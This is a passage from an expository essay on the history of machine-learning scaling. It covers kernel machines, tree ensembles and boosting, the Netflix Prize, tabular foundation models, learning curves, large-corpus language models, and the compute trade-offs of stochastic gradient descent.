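On 10,000 test digits, the gap between error rates of 1.1 and 0.95 per cent is only 15 digits, which could easily be luck, so the SVM and LeNet-5 were about equally accurate. The SVM did this without any knowledge of images. It would have done just as well if someone had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, whereas a convolutional network depends on their layout. But the SVM was slow to use. Because it had many support vectors, the ordinary version needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to read one digit, compared with about 400,000 for LeNet-5. A compressed version needed about 650,000.

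The close results help explain why the two sides were willing to bet in March 1995. LeCun witnessed the signed page, which contained two wagers, each for a dinner. Retellings often leave out Jackel's, which was about the theory. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton mentions a further clause, under which Vapnik would still win if he worked out the theory himself. Vapnik's own wager covered only networks essentially like those of 1995, and neither wager addressed what would happen if someone trained either method with a thousand times more compute. For a while, opinion favored Vapnik. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a Princeton course in the fall of 2008 that left its writer thinking neural networks were a backwater.

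Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2007) came closest to trying this with SVMs, in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*. They generated distorted copies of the MNIST digits until they had 8.1 million training examples. A full kernel matrix would have taken about 525 terabytes, so their program instead processed examples one at a time, kept those likely to become support vectors, and discarded the rest. Training took eight days on one processor and brought the test error to 0.67 per cent. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel trained on only the original digits has a test error of about 1.4 per cent, so 135 times as many examples roughly halved the error.

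This showed that SVMs could handle millions of examples, but other methods had already done better on these digits. DeCoste and Schölkopf had reached 0.56 per cent error in 2002 by making shifted copies of only the support vectors, and Simard, Steinkraus and Platt had reached 0.4 per cent in 2003 with a convolutional network and more elaborate distortions. Most of the 8.1 million examples were there to teach the SVM that a digit stays the same when it moves or bends a little, and a convolutional network has part of this knowledge built in.

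### A similarity measure fixed in advance

The need for so many distorted copies suggests a limit separate from the computation required to solve the training problem. In his lecture, Hinton called SVMs a clever reincarnation of perceptrons and described them in two ways. In the first, the kernel acts as a huge layer of fixed features, followed by a single layer of trained weights. In the second, each training example is a template, and the kernel measures how well a new case matches it overall. Either way, the researcher chooses the features before training starts, and adding data doesn't change them.

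A generic kernel is a poor choice for images. The Gaussian kernel compares two images pixel by pixel, so it may give a thinly drawn digit shifted two pixels to the right a lower similarity score with the original than a different digit in the same place.

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) made this complaint mathematically precise in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*. A sum of k Gaussians of equal width, plus a constant, can change sign at most 2k times along any straight line through the input space. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel classifies by the sign of such a sum, with one Gaussian per support vector. If the correct class changes 1,000 times along a line, the SVM therefore needs at least 500 support vectors, and so at least 500 training examples, to reproduce every change. This is true even if the classes form regular stripes that a short formula could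 describe.

Their most extreme example is parity, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. Changing any one input changes the answer, so the nearest neighbours of a case are all misleading. They proved that with d inputs, a Gaussian kernel machine centred on these cases needs at least 2^(d−1) of them to compute parity. With 30 inputs, that is more than 500 million cases, whereas a neural network can compute parity with 30 hidden units.

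Bengio and LeCun extended this result into a broader argument in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007). They argued that kernel machines are shallow, with one layer of templates and one layer of weights, and that some functions that a deep network can represent compactly need an enormous number of units in a shallow one. Vision and language seemed likely to involve such functions, so they thought researchers should be willing to give up convexity for depth.

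The parity proof is weaker support for this than it looks. It shows that a small network can represent parity, but not that training will find that network. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) later showed that when the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs, the gradient contains almost no information about which subset it is, so training a deep network fails too. The parity proof also covers only local kernels such as the Gaussian, and someone who understands a problem well can design a better kernel for it.

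An experiment in Huang and LeCun's *Large-scale Learning with SVM and Convolutional Nets for Generic Object Categorization* (2006) is more persuasive, because it changed the features and kept the classifier. They used photographs of toy animals, people, planes, trucks and cars, with varied lighting, viewpoints and cluttered backgrounds. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel misclassified 43.3 per cent of the test images when it worked from the pixels, while a convolutional network misclassified 7.2 per cent. When they trained a Gaussian SVM on the features that the network had learned, the error fell to 5.9 per cent. So the SVM was a slightly better final classifier than the network's own last layer, but it needed a better description of the image than the raw pixels.

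### How fast kernel error falls on real images

In *Asymptotic Learning Curves of Kernel Methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020) found that error falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples. They measured β at about 0.4 for MNIST digits and about 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The Gaussian kernel and the less smooth Laplace kernel gave similar exponents, so swapping one generic kernel for another would not have helped much.

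Combining these exponents with the cost of an exact solver gives a rough idea of the returns to compute.

| Data | Examples needed to halve the error | Compute at n² | Compute at n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (β = 0.4) | 5.7 times as many | 32 times | 180 times |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (β = 0.1) | about 1,000 times as many | 1 million times | 1 billion times |

For digits, the extra compute could be worthwhile. For photographs, the scaling exponent for compute is between 0.03 and 0.05, and the upper figure matches the exponent for language models. A shallow slope therefore cannot be the whole reason kernels lost, although the tasks and error measures differ, so the match doesn't show that the two methods were equally good. Developers of language models could find the text they needed on the internet, while someone training an SVM on photographs needed a thousand times as many labelled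 examples each time, and a computer that could compare them in pairs.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) explained where such slopes come from in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*. A kernel determines how many examples each pattern takes to learn, so as the training set grows, the kernel machine learns the patterns that need the fewest examples first. For common kernels, with data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, patterns that combine k input variables take on the order of d^k examples. With 100 variables, simple trends take about a hundred examples, pairwise interactions about ten thousand, and three-way interactions about a million. Real images are far less evenly spread, so learning from them takes fewer examples than this.

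In the model by Zou and colleagues, training picks up patterns in order of how common they are. With a kernel method, the kernel sets the order, and if the useful patterns come late in that order, most of the data goes into ruling out useless ones. The same analysis covers extremely wide neural networks when training barely changes their features. These networks behave like kernel machines and have the same slow learning curve. This suggests that whether features are fixed or learned matters more than whether the model is a kernel machine or a neural network.

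### Replies from the kernel side

Researchers who worked on kernels found a way around the pairwise cost fairly early. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replaced the kernel's infinite feature list with a short random one. For the Gaussian kernel, each of D features has the form

φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(w · x + b)

with w drawn at random from a normal distribution and b drawn evenly between 0 and 2π. The dot product of two such lists is close to K(x, z), with a typical error that shrinks as 1/√D. A program can then train an ordinary linear classifier on the random features, and the work per pass grows in proportion to n. With a million examples and 5,000 features, the table has 5 billion entries in place of a trillion, and the computer can generate it in batches and never store it.

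In their test on 522,000 records of forest cover, an exact SVM took 44 hours and reached an error of 2.2 per cent. A second kind of random feature, which sorts examples into randomly placed boxes, matched that error in 25 minutes. The cosine features took 71 minutes and had an error of 11.6 per cent, so approximation sometimes made the results much less accurate. Faster hardware also helped. Glasmachers (2022) ran an approximate solver on several graphics processors and trained a large-margin classifier on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, in 24 minutes.

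Once kernel methods needed less computation, they did very well on speech. Huang, Avron and colleagues (2014) reported in *Kernel Methods Match Deep Neural Networks on TIMIT* that kernel models with very large sets of random features matched the best deep networks on TIMIT, a standard collection of spoken sentences. May, Garakani and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison on four speech datasets in *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition*. Their kernel models' error rates ranged from 0.5 percentage points lower than the networks' to 0.1 points higher.

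These results count against the strongest form of Bengio and LeCun's argument, since a shallow method did about as well as deep ones on a hard perceptual task. But the 2019 comparison used fully connected networks, without the convolutional or recurrent structure that suits speech. Speech researchers had also spent decades designing the acoustic measurements that both methods received as input, so much of the work of finding features was already done. And May's team replaced unhelpful random features with newly drawn ones, which is a modest way of learning features from data.

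The gap between kernels and networks was harder to close on photographs. In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) designed a simple convolutional network and then a kernel that mimics its structure, including its built-in assumptions about how images are laid out. The kernel reached 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is very good for a fixed similarity measure. Those assumptions brought its accuracy close to the network's 96 per cent, but it still made two and a half times as many errors as the network, which could adapt its features.

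More recent work lets the kernel adapt too. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) described the recursive feature machine in *Mechanism for Feature Learning in Neural Networks and Backpropagation-free Machine Learning Models*. It measures the distance between two examples as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), where M is a table of numbers that sets how much each input, and each combination of inputs, counts. Training alternates between two steps:

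1. Solve the usual kernel problem with the current M, which at the start treats all inputs equally.
2. Measure how steeply the resulting prediction changes with each input, average the products of these slopes over the training examples, and use the result as the new M.

Suppose only two of 100 inputs affect the answer. After the first round, the prediction will usually be a little more sensitive to those two inputs, so M gives them more weight. In the next round, the kernel treats examples that differ only in the other 98 inputs as more similar, so it can generalise from one to another. After several rounds, the problem is close to one with only two inputs, which takes far fewer examples to learn.

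Extra compute can also improve the method's accuracy on new examples by changing the features. In *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) tested the method on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. The kernel machine fitted its training examples perfectly from the first round, so an ordinary SVM user would have had no reason to continue, but its accuracy on new sums was near zero. Later rounds changed the features while keeping the same examples and type of kernel, and accuracy rose sharply until it was perfect.

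Together with Huang and LeCun's experiment, this is good evidence that fixed features, rather than kernels themselves, were the main obstacle on tasks where the raw inputs are a poor guide to similarity. The computation needed to compare every pair of examples was a separate and more tractable problem, and solving it in 2007 did not make kernels perform as well as networks on photographs. It is still unclear how well kernels that learn features can perform. Their strongest results are on tables of data, such as customer or medical records. In *xRFM*, Beaglehole, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) used a decision tree to split large datasets into parts small enough for a kernel solver, and fitted a recursive feature machine to each part. Compared with 31 other methods, theirs performed best across 100 datasets where the task was to predict a number, and was competitive with the best across 200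 classification datasets.

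## Ensembles, 1990 to 2009: gains that level off

Long before xRFM, the usual choice for tables of customer or medical records was an ensemble of decision trees. An ensemble is a group of models that make a joint prediction. It is a simple way to use more compute, since ten times the computing time is enough to train ten times as many models. A larger ensemble rarely did much worse than a smaller one, which was not true of the period's neural networks. But adding more models usually stopped helping early on.

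### How bagging and random forests work

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. The electricity company's tree might split days by whether the temperature is below 12 degrees, then split the cold days by whether they fall on a weekend. Each day ends up in a group called a leaf, and the tree's prediction is the average demand of the training days in that leaf. The training program builds the tree from the top, choosing at each point the question that most reduces the error. A tree with many small leaves has low bias because it can follow almost any pattern. It also has high variance, because replacing a few training days can change the first question and therefore the whole tree.

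The statistician Leo Breiman made use of this instability in bagging, a method he introduced in the mid-1990s:

1. From n training examples, draw n at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some examples will appear several times and about 37 per cent not at all.
2. Grow a large tree on this sample.
3. Repeat both steps until there are B trees.
4. For a new case, average the trees' predictions, or take a majority vote if the answer is a class.

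A random forest differs only in step 2. At each question, the program can choose from only a few randomly picked inputs. Without this restriction, nearly every tree would start with the temperature, and the trees would make many of the same mistakes.

### Why adding trees stops helping

Suppose each tree's prediction has variance s², and the predictions of any two trees have correlation r. The variance of the sum of B predictions is B·s² for the trees themselves plus B(B − 1)·r·s² for the pairs. Dividing by B² gives the variance of the average:

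r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/B

Only the second term shrinks as B grows. With s² = 1 and r = 0.3, the variance levels off quickly.

| Trees | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 0.3007 |

Averaging ten trees removes 63 per cent of a single tree's variance. Going from 100 to 1,000 trees takes ten times the compute and removes about 2 per cent of the remaining variance.

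Adding more trees can't bring the variance below 0.3. The remaining variance comes from the training records, which all the trees share. If the few freezing days on record happened to have unusually high demand, most trees will predict too much demand for the next freezing day. Averaging can't cancel a mistake that most of the trees make, though more records could correct it.

Averaging also leaves bias unchanged, because the average of many trees has the same expected value as a single tree. On a day colder than any on record, each tree predicts the average demand of the days in its coldest leaf. These predictions are probably too low, and so is their average.

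Lowering r therefore lowers the limit, which raising B cannot do. With r = 0.1, the limit would be 0.1 instead of 0.3. But trees that choose from fewer inputs are also less accurate individually, so restricting the choice too far makes the ensemble less accurate.

For classification, Breiman proved in *Random Forests* (2001) that a forest's error converges to a fixed value as the number of trees grows. That value is the share of cases for which a randomly grown tree is more likely to vote for some particular wrong class than for the right one. Suppose there are two classes, and each randomly grown tree has a 60 per cent chance of classifying a certain case correctly. A vote of 101 trees is then right about 98 per cent of the time. If each tree's chance is only 40 per cent, the vote is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. More trees make the outcome of each vote more certain, whether it is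 right or wrong. Breiman concluded that adding trees does not make a forest overfit.

Even a limited gain can be useful when data is fixed and compute is plentiful, so researchers have tried ensembles of language models where text is scarce.

### Boosting: each tree corrects the others

Boosting also combines many trees, but it trains them one after another, so that each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. In gradient boosting, the program starts with a simple prediction, such as the average, and trains a tree to predict its error on each training example. It then adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction and repeats. Suppose average demand is 700 megawatts and demand on one cold day was 900. If each tree predicts the remaining error exactly and the program adds a tenth of its output, the first tree raises the prediction to 720, and after 20 trees the error is about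 24 megawatts.

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995, does something similar for classification. After each round it gives more weight to the examples that the latest tree misclassified, so they have more influence on the next tree. The final prediction is a vote in which more accurate trees count for more.

The formula for averages doesn't apply to boosting, because each tree's training depends on the errors of the earlier ones. Boosting can reduce bias as well as variance, so even trees with only two or three questions can add up to an accurate model. But each tree also makes the combined model more flexible. By the usual reasoning about bias and variance, test error should eventually rise, most likely soon after the model fits every training example.

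*Boosting the margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) reported that test error often kept falling as boosting added more trees, even after training error had reached zero. In its best-known example, which involved recognising printed letters, five trees classified every training example correctly and had a test error of 8.4 per cent. With 1,000 trees, the test error was 3.1 per cent.

Schapire and colleagues explained this with the margin, here meaning the weighted share of votes for the right class minus the largest share for any wrong one. Votes of 55 to 45 and 90 to 10 can both be correct, but their margins are 0.1 and 0.8. Further rounds of boosting can't lower a training error of zero, but they can raise the small margins, and an example with a large margin is less likely to be right by luck. Using mathematics that came partly from Vapnik's work on support vector machines, they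 proved a limit on test error that depends on the margins, the number of examples and the complexity of a single tree, but not on the number of trees. The explanation is incomplete, because Breiman soon built a variant of boosting whose smallest margins were larger than AdaBoost's but whose test error was higher.

Later experiments showed that AdaBoost does overfit when many of the training labels are wrong. If each tree misclassifies 30 per cent of the weighted examples, a misclassified example gains weight by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, relative to a correctly classified one. After five misclassifications in a row, it has about 69 times the weight of an example that every tree got right. The trees are likely to keep misclassifying a wrongly labelled example, so more and more of the training goes into fitting wrong labels. Random forests are less sensitive to wrong labels because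 they never increase an example's weight. Capping the weights can protect boosting, and so can stopping when the error on held-out examples starts to rise, though at that point more compute would make the predictions worse.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Contestants received about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, which 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. Netflix measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars. Cinematch had an RMSE of about 0.95.

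Teams soon found that blends of many models did best. The table shows how much the leading entries improved on Cinematch.

| Entry | Models blended | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method of the 2007 winners | 1 | 6.3% |
| The same with a second method | 2 | 7.5% |
| Small blend, 2007 | 11 | 8% |
| Progress Prize, 2007 | 107 | 8.43% |
| Progress Prize, 2008 | over 100 from one of the two teams alone | 9.44% |
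| Grand Prize, 2009 | about 820 | 10.09% |

According to *Big & Personal* (2013), by Xavier Amatriain of Netflix, the more accurate of the two main methods in the 2007 blend was matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The other, a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, was slightly less accurate but made different mistakes, so it still improved the blend. The remaining 105 models added less than one percentage point. The winning team, BellKor from AT&T, wrote in its report that "far fewer results are really necessary" (quoted in the blog post *bellkor algorithm overview*, 2008). It advised working on substantially different approaches instead of refining a single one.

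The next year's results support that advice. In *The BellKor 2008 Solution to the Netflix Prize*, Bell, Koren and Volinsky (2008) again blended over 100 results, but their improvement on Cinematch rose to about 9.2 per cent. They credited newer methods with better performance, and much of that year's work in the contest was on how ratings change over time. *Netflix Progress Prize 2008 awarded to team BellKor in BigChaos* (KDnuggets, 2008) reported that combining their results with those of a second team, BigChaos, brought the improvement to 9.44 per cent.

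By 2009 these teams had joined with a third and were training models for the blend. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, explain that the most useful additions had low error and a low correlation with the models already in the blend. They trained many models past the point where each was most accurate by itself, because the blend kept improving. Random forests involve the same trade-off, since somewhat worse trees can make a better forest if they are less alike.

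The final blend of about 820 predictors was much larger than it needed to be. Töscher and colleagues found that 18 predictors were enough to pass the 10 per cent target on the ratings behind the public leaderboard. However, 11 of those 18 were blends of other predictors, so reaching the target still took many more than 18 models.

Besides overlap between models, inconsistency in people's ratings may have kept the final gains small, because it limits how accurate any prediction can be. Amatriain writes that this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold and may help explain why the last small improvements took so much effort. The contest therefore can't show how much of the slowdown came from overlap and how much from inconsistent ratings.

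Netflix put only the two main methods from 2007 into use, which together gave about three quarters of the winning improvement. Before deployment, its engineers had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, with new ratings arriving constantly. Netflix also tested some methods from the final blend, but judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company was moving to streaming, where predicting star ratings was only a small part of choosing what to recommend.

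### Tree ensembles and pretrained models on tables

Boosted trees remained the standard method for tabular data long after neural networks had taken over images and text. In 2025, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues launched *TabArena*, a public leaderboard based on 51 datasets. They found that boosted trees were still competitive, that neural networks had caught up when given more time and combined into ensembles, and that blends of different kinds of model did best.

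The main challenge now comes from pretrained models such as TabPFN, which first appeared in 2022. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained on millions of artificial tables. In each table, the network gets some rows with their answers and learns to predict the answers for the others. A user then supplies a real table, and the network fills in the missing answers without further training.

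This gives extra compute a use that it didn't have in a forest. The trees in a forest all learn from one table, so they soon learn all they can from it, whereas a computer can generate artificial tables without end. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) trained models with 27, 61 and 214 million parameters, which took about 800, 3,600 and 11,600 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Accuracy rose with size in every comparison they made. The larger models also trained on more tables, so size may not account for all of the gain.

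Pretrained models now lead on most small and medium tables. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with eight older methods on 142 datasets. At least one pretrained model clearly beat all the older methods on half of the datasets and matched the best of them on another fifth. But tuned trees and ordinary neural networks still won on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, such as when a model makes predictions for a hospital that wasn't in its training data. Several team members work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, so they had no obvious incentive to find these weaknesses.

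The gap has since narrowed. In September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranked the company's new model first overall on the same collection of datasets. Boosted trees no longer led on large and grouped tables either, where ensembles of tuned neural networks still did best. The top ten entries on TabArena were all pretrained models or automated systems that tune and combine many models. The lead changes quickly. In November, Qu and colleagues and Kong (2026), whose *Mitra-v2* describes Amazon's model, both reported leading results on TabArena.

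Tests in particular fields are less one-sided. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), an earlier version, TabPFN-3, beat the boosted-tree program CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods across 94 biomedical datasets. A pretrained model had the best average rank, but the differences among the top ten methods were not statistically significant. These ten included CatBoost, LightGBM (another boosted-tree program) and xRFM. The test did not include the newest pretrained models.

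Trees are also much faster to use. In the biomedical tests, CatBoost typically took about 0.05 seconds to make a thousand predictions, while the top-ranked pretrained model took 24 seconds. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) found a similar trade-off in forecasting company earnings, where Google's pretrained TabFM was the most accurate but several tree models were faster. The gap widens on very large tables. According to Prior Labs, beyond about 128,000 training rows, the running time of its models grows with the square of the number of rows, the same kind of growth that held back kernel methods.

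The pretrained models still average predictions, but only on a small scale. TabPFN-3.5 normally averages eight, each from a differently rearranged copy of the table, and the largest Kumo model averages 16.

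## Large datasets, 1993 to 2009: data began to pay before compute did

Averaging more trees soon stops helping because all the trees learn from the same records. Collecting more records removes that limit, and some of the earliest successful forecasts in machine learning predicted how much additional examples would help. A Bell Labs group that included Jackel and Vapnik, who took opposite sides of the later bet, published one in 1993. They had 60,000 handwritten digits, and training a single network on all of them could take three weeks, so they didn't have time to try every design at full size. They also couldn't just pick the design that did best on 10,000 digits, because learning curves can cross and another design might do better on all 60,000.

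Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, therefore measured each design on several small training sets and extrapolated. With few examples a classifier can fit nearly all of them, so its training error is low and its test error high. As the number of examples n grows, the two errors approach a common value a:

test error = a + b/n^α

training error = a − b/n^α

The sum of the two errors is 2a, and the difference is 2b/n^α, which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Suppose a classifier has a test error of 10 per cent and a training error of 4 per cent with 1,000 examples, and 8.5 and 5.5 per cent with 4,000. The sum is 14 both times, so a is 7 per cent. The difference halved when n quadrupled, so α is ½. With 64,000 examples, the test error should be about 7.4 per cent. By this estimate, the classifier will never get below 7 per cent, so the researcher can spend the three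 weeks on another one.

The group tried this on LeNet and a larger version with more feature detectors. From three measurements on up to 12,000 digits, they predicted that the larger network's error on the full set would be less than half of LeNet's. They then trained the larger network on all 60,000 digits, and its error was close to the forecast. This was a fivefold extrapolation for one network, though the method also worked well on simpler classifiers. The forecast covered only the effect of more data, with each network's size fixed. The term *a* includes the approximation error, which more examples can't remove.

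### A thousand times more text

Language researchers had far more text available than they used. Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft Research wanted to improve a grammar checker, and before designing a better algorithm, they tried training existing ones on much more data. Their task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand. Yet earlier work on this task had used less than a million words.

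Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, collected a billion words of text and trained four methods on increasingly large portions of it. They tested each method on a million words from the Wall Street Journal that were not in the training text. Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of words, rose by a roughly constant amount each time the training text grew tenfold, and no method had levelled off by a billion words.

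The ranking of the methods changed as the dataset grew. The simplest method looked only at the words immediately before and after the gap, and picked the candidate that had appeared most often between them. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, reports that this method was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. The worst method with about 20 million words beat the best method with one million. Many papers of the time reported small differences between methods on a million words or less, and the change in ranking gave little reason to expect such differences to hold on larger datasets.

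More data also made combining models less useful. When one of two methods was wrong, the other was right 26 per cent of the time with a million words of training data, but 16 per cent with a billion. Voting among three methods helped on very small training sets, added little beyond a million words, and lowered accuracy on the largest sets.

Banko and Brill looked at a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57 per cent of them, the sentence contained a useful clue that the method had never seen in training, so more text might have helped. In 42 per cent, the nearby words were not enough to settle the answer, so a method that looked only at those words would have failed however much text it was trained on.

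Most tasks also lack free labels. Banko and Brill estimated that checking grammatical tags on a billion words by hand would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. They had the computer label the extra text instead, keeping only cases on which ten classifiers agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent as the text grew from 1 million to about 100 million words, then fell to 95.9 per cent at 500 million. With a billion correctly labelled words, accuracy was 98.8 per cent.

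### Translation by counting

Machine translation could use far more text because one of its main components needed no labels. To translate a foreign sentence f, a statistical system looks for the English sentence e that maximises

P(e) · P(f | e)

The first factor is a language model, which estimates how likely e is as a piece of English and can be trained on any English text. The second, the probability of f given e, comes from parallel text, meaning documents that exist in both languages.

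The usual language model was an n-gram model, a table of how often each sequence of up to n words occurs. If "strong" appears 100,000 times in the text and "strong tea" 800 times, the probability of "tea" after "strong" is 0.008. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2008), a patent application for Google's system, describes what to do when a sequence is missing from the table. The program drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a penalty, which can be a constant.

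Rosenfeld (2000) passed on an informal estimate from IBM that language models using three-word sequences would probably stop improving within a few billion words of training text. Franz Och, who had joined Google in 2004, showed that models using five-word sequences kept improving beyond that. His *Statistical Machine Translation* (2005) reported results for Arabic to English as the language model's training text grew from 75 million words to 18 billion, and then to 219 billion words from the web. He scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. Each doubling of news text for the language model added about 0.5 points, and each doubling of parallel text about 2.5.

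Half a point per doubling is a small gain, and Och warned that on a test of 20,000 words, a difference of less than about one point could be chance. But going from 75 million to 18 billion words is about eight doublings, or roughly 4 points, and such a steady rise is hard to attribute to chance. A 2007 paper by Brants and his colleagues at Google extended the approach to 2 trillion words. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, cite that paper as evidence that BLEU rises with the logarithm of the amount of training data, and compare it with the later scaling laws for neural language models.

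Text from the web was less reliable. In *Deviations in language models on the web*, Osborne (2010) wrote that he had built a model from 144 billion words of web text, after removing duplicates and spam, and found it almost impossible to improve translation with such data. He suspected that word frequencies on the web differed from those in edited text.

### Why a table of counts has little use for compute

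Och's project did need large computers. In Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), he recalled that before he joined Google, his team's few machines took days to translate one sentence. At Google, the table for the web text held 45.6 billion different five-word sequences and took up 1.5 terabytes. But training the language model was mostly counting, and most of the hardware was used to store the table and search it for good translations.

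Counting sequences of one to five words in 219 billion words of text takes about a trillion additions. A neural network with one parameter for each distinct five-word sequence would need about 6 × 10^22 operations to process the same text once, about 50 billion times as many. A second pass of counting would give the same counts, so extra compute is useful only with more text or a bigger table.

A bigger table does help. Chelba (2017), in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, compared models built from 230 billion words at Google. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, was 190 with a table of 15 million sequences and 108 with one of 12.7 billion. The larger table also used five-word sequences instead of three-word ones, so both changes contributed. Even with so much text, 23 per cent of the five-word sequences in the test were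 missing from it.

The gaps are a serious problem because a table can't generalise from one word to a similar one. A thousand occurrences of "flew to Paris" don't make "flew to Lisbon" any more likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^25 possible five-word sequences, so no amount of text will cover them all. Two thirds of the five-word sequences in Och's table had occurred only once.

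A small neural network could fill some of these gaps by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar words getting similar lists. *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Schwenk and Koehn, 2008) used networks of this kind to choose among a strong system's candidate translations, and gained over 2 BLEU points. At Och's rate of half a point per doubling, the same gain would have taken 16 times as much news text. The comparison is rough because the systems and tests were different, but it suggests that learned features could already replace a great deal of data.

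Saphra and colleagues attribute Google's early lead to its taking advantage of years of cheaper computing that researchers had ignored. Google caught up quickly, and after that each further gain required twice the text, and so either twice the hardware or a wait for better machines. By 2013 an academic group with modest hardware and more efficient software had convincingly won the annual contest for translation into English. Google's statistical system remained a lookup table of phrases until neural networks replaced it.

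### When computing time becomes the limit

Methods that adjust parameters to reduce a loss can use more compute than a table of counts can, but many couldn't keep up with growing datasets. Bottou and Bousquet pointed out that since nearly every computer produces data, the amount of data grows roughly in line with computing power. If both grow tenfold, a method whose compute rises with the square of the number of examples needs 100 times the compute but has only ten times as much. The compute needed by exact kernel solvers rose at least that fast.

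Training on the same dataset can be limited by compute on a slow computer and by data on a fast one. When data is the limit, there is time to spare, so it is best to use every example and solve the optimisation as exactly as possible. When compute is the limit, an exact solution is unnecessarily precise, because the best fit to the training examples is only an estimate of the best fit to new cases.

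Bottou and Bousquet compared methods by how long each takes to bring the training loss within a tolerance ρ of its minimum. Ordinary gradient descent, also called batch gradient descent, looks at all n examples before each step, where stochastic gradient descent looks at one. Leaving out constant factors, the number of times each method has to process an example is

batch: n · κ · ln(1/ρ)

stochastic: ν · κ² / ρ

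κ measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions, which slows both methods, and ν measures how much the corrections from single examples disagree. The batch formula includes 1/ρ only through its logarithm, so extra precision takes little extra computation. Run long enough, batch descent is in effect an exact solver. The stochastic method needs ten times as many steps for ten times the precision, but its formula doesn't include n.

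Suppose κ and ν are both 10 and the tolerance is 0.001.

| Training examples | Examples processed, batch | Examples processed, stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 69 million | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 69 billion | 1 million |

With a thousand examples, the batch method is about 14 times faster than the stochastic one. The two are equal at around 14,500 examples. With a billion, the stochastic method needs only 1/69,000 of the batch method's compute and uses at most a thousandth of the data. If the tolerance were a thousand times smaller, the batch method would take only twice as long, while the stochastic method would take a thousand times as long. The extra precision is worth having only if the error from too few examples is already below that smaller tolerance.

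More sophisticated steps do little to change this. A stochastic method that also uses the curvature of the loss removes the factor κ², here 100, but each step takes time proportional to the square of the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters, each step takes about 1,000 times as long, so the crude method is still about ten times faster.

The training method also affects how much extra compute helps. Batch descent needs both more steps and more examples to reach a lower test error. Under Bottou and Bousquet's bounds, if estimation error falls as 1/√n, halving the excess error takes a little over four times the compute with batch descent and twice the compute with stochastic descent. For kernel solvers, when estimation error falls at the same rate, it takes 16 to 64 times the compute.

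Compute could therefore become the limiting input. When examples are plentiful and each takes a fixed amount of work, a faster computer can learn from more of them in the same time. The bounds assume a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks lack, but part of stochastic descent's advantage carries over to losses with many minima. Kakade's lecture slides, *Optimization for Big data*, give bounds for that case, and again the work grows with n for batch descent but not for stochastic descent. Those bounds only guarantee reaching a point where the loss is nearly flat, which need not be a good solution.

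Bottou and Bousquet also kept the family of models fixed and left approximation error out of their analysis, so their bounds don't cover the limit on accuracy that a simple model with fixed features soon reaches on a huge dataset.

### Building ImageNet

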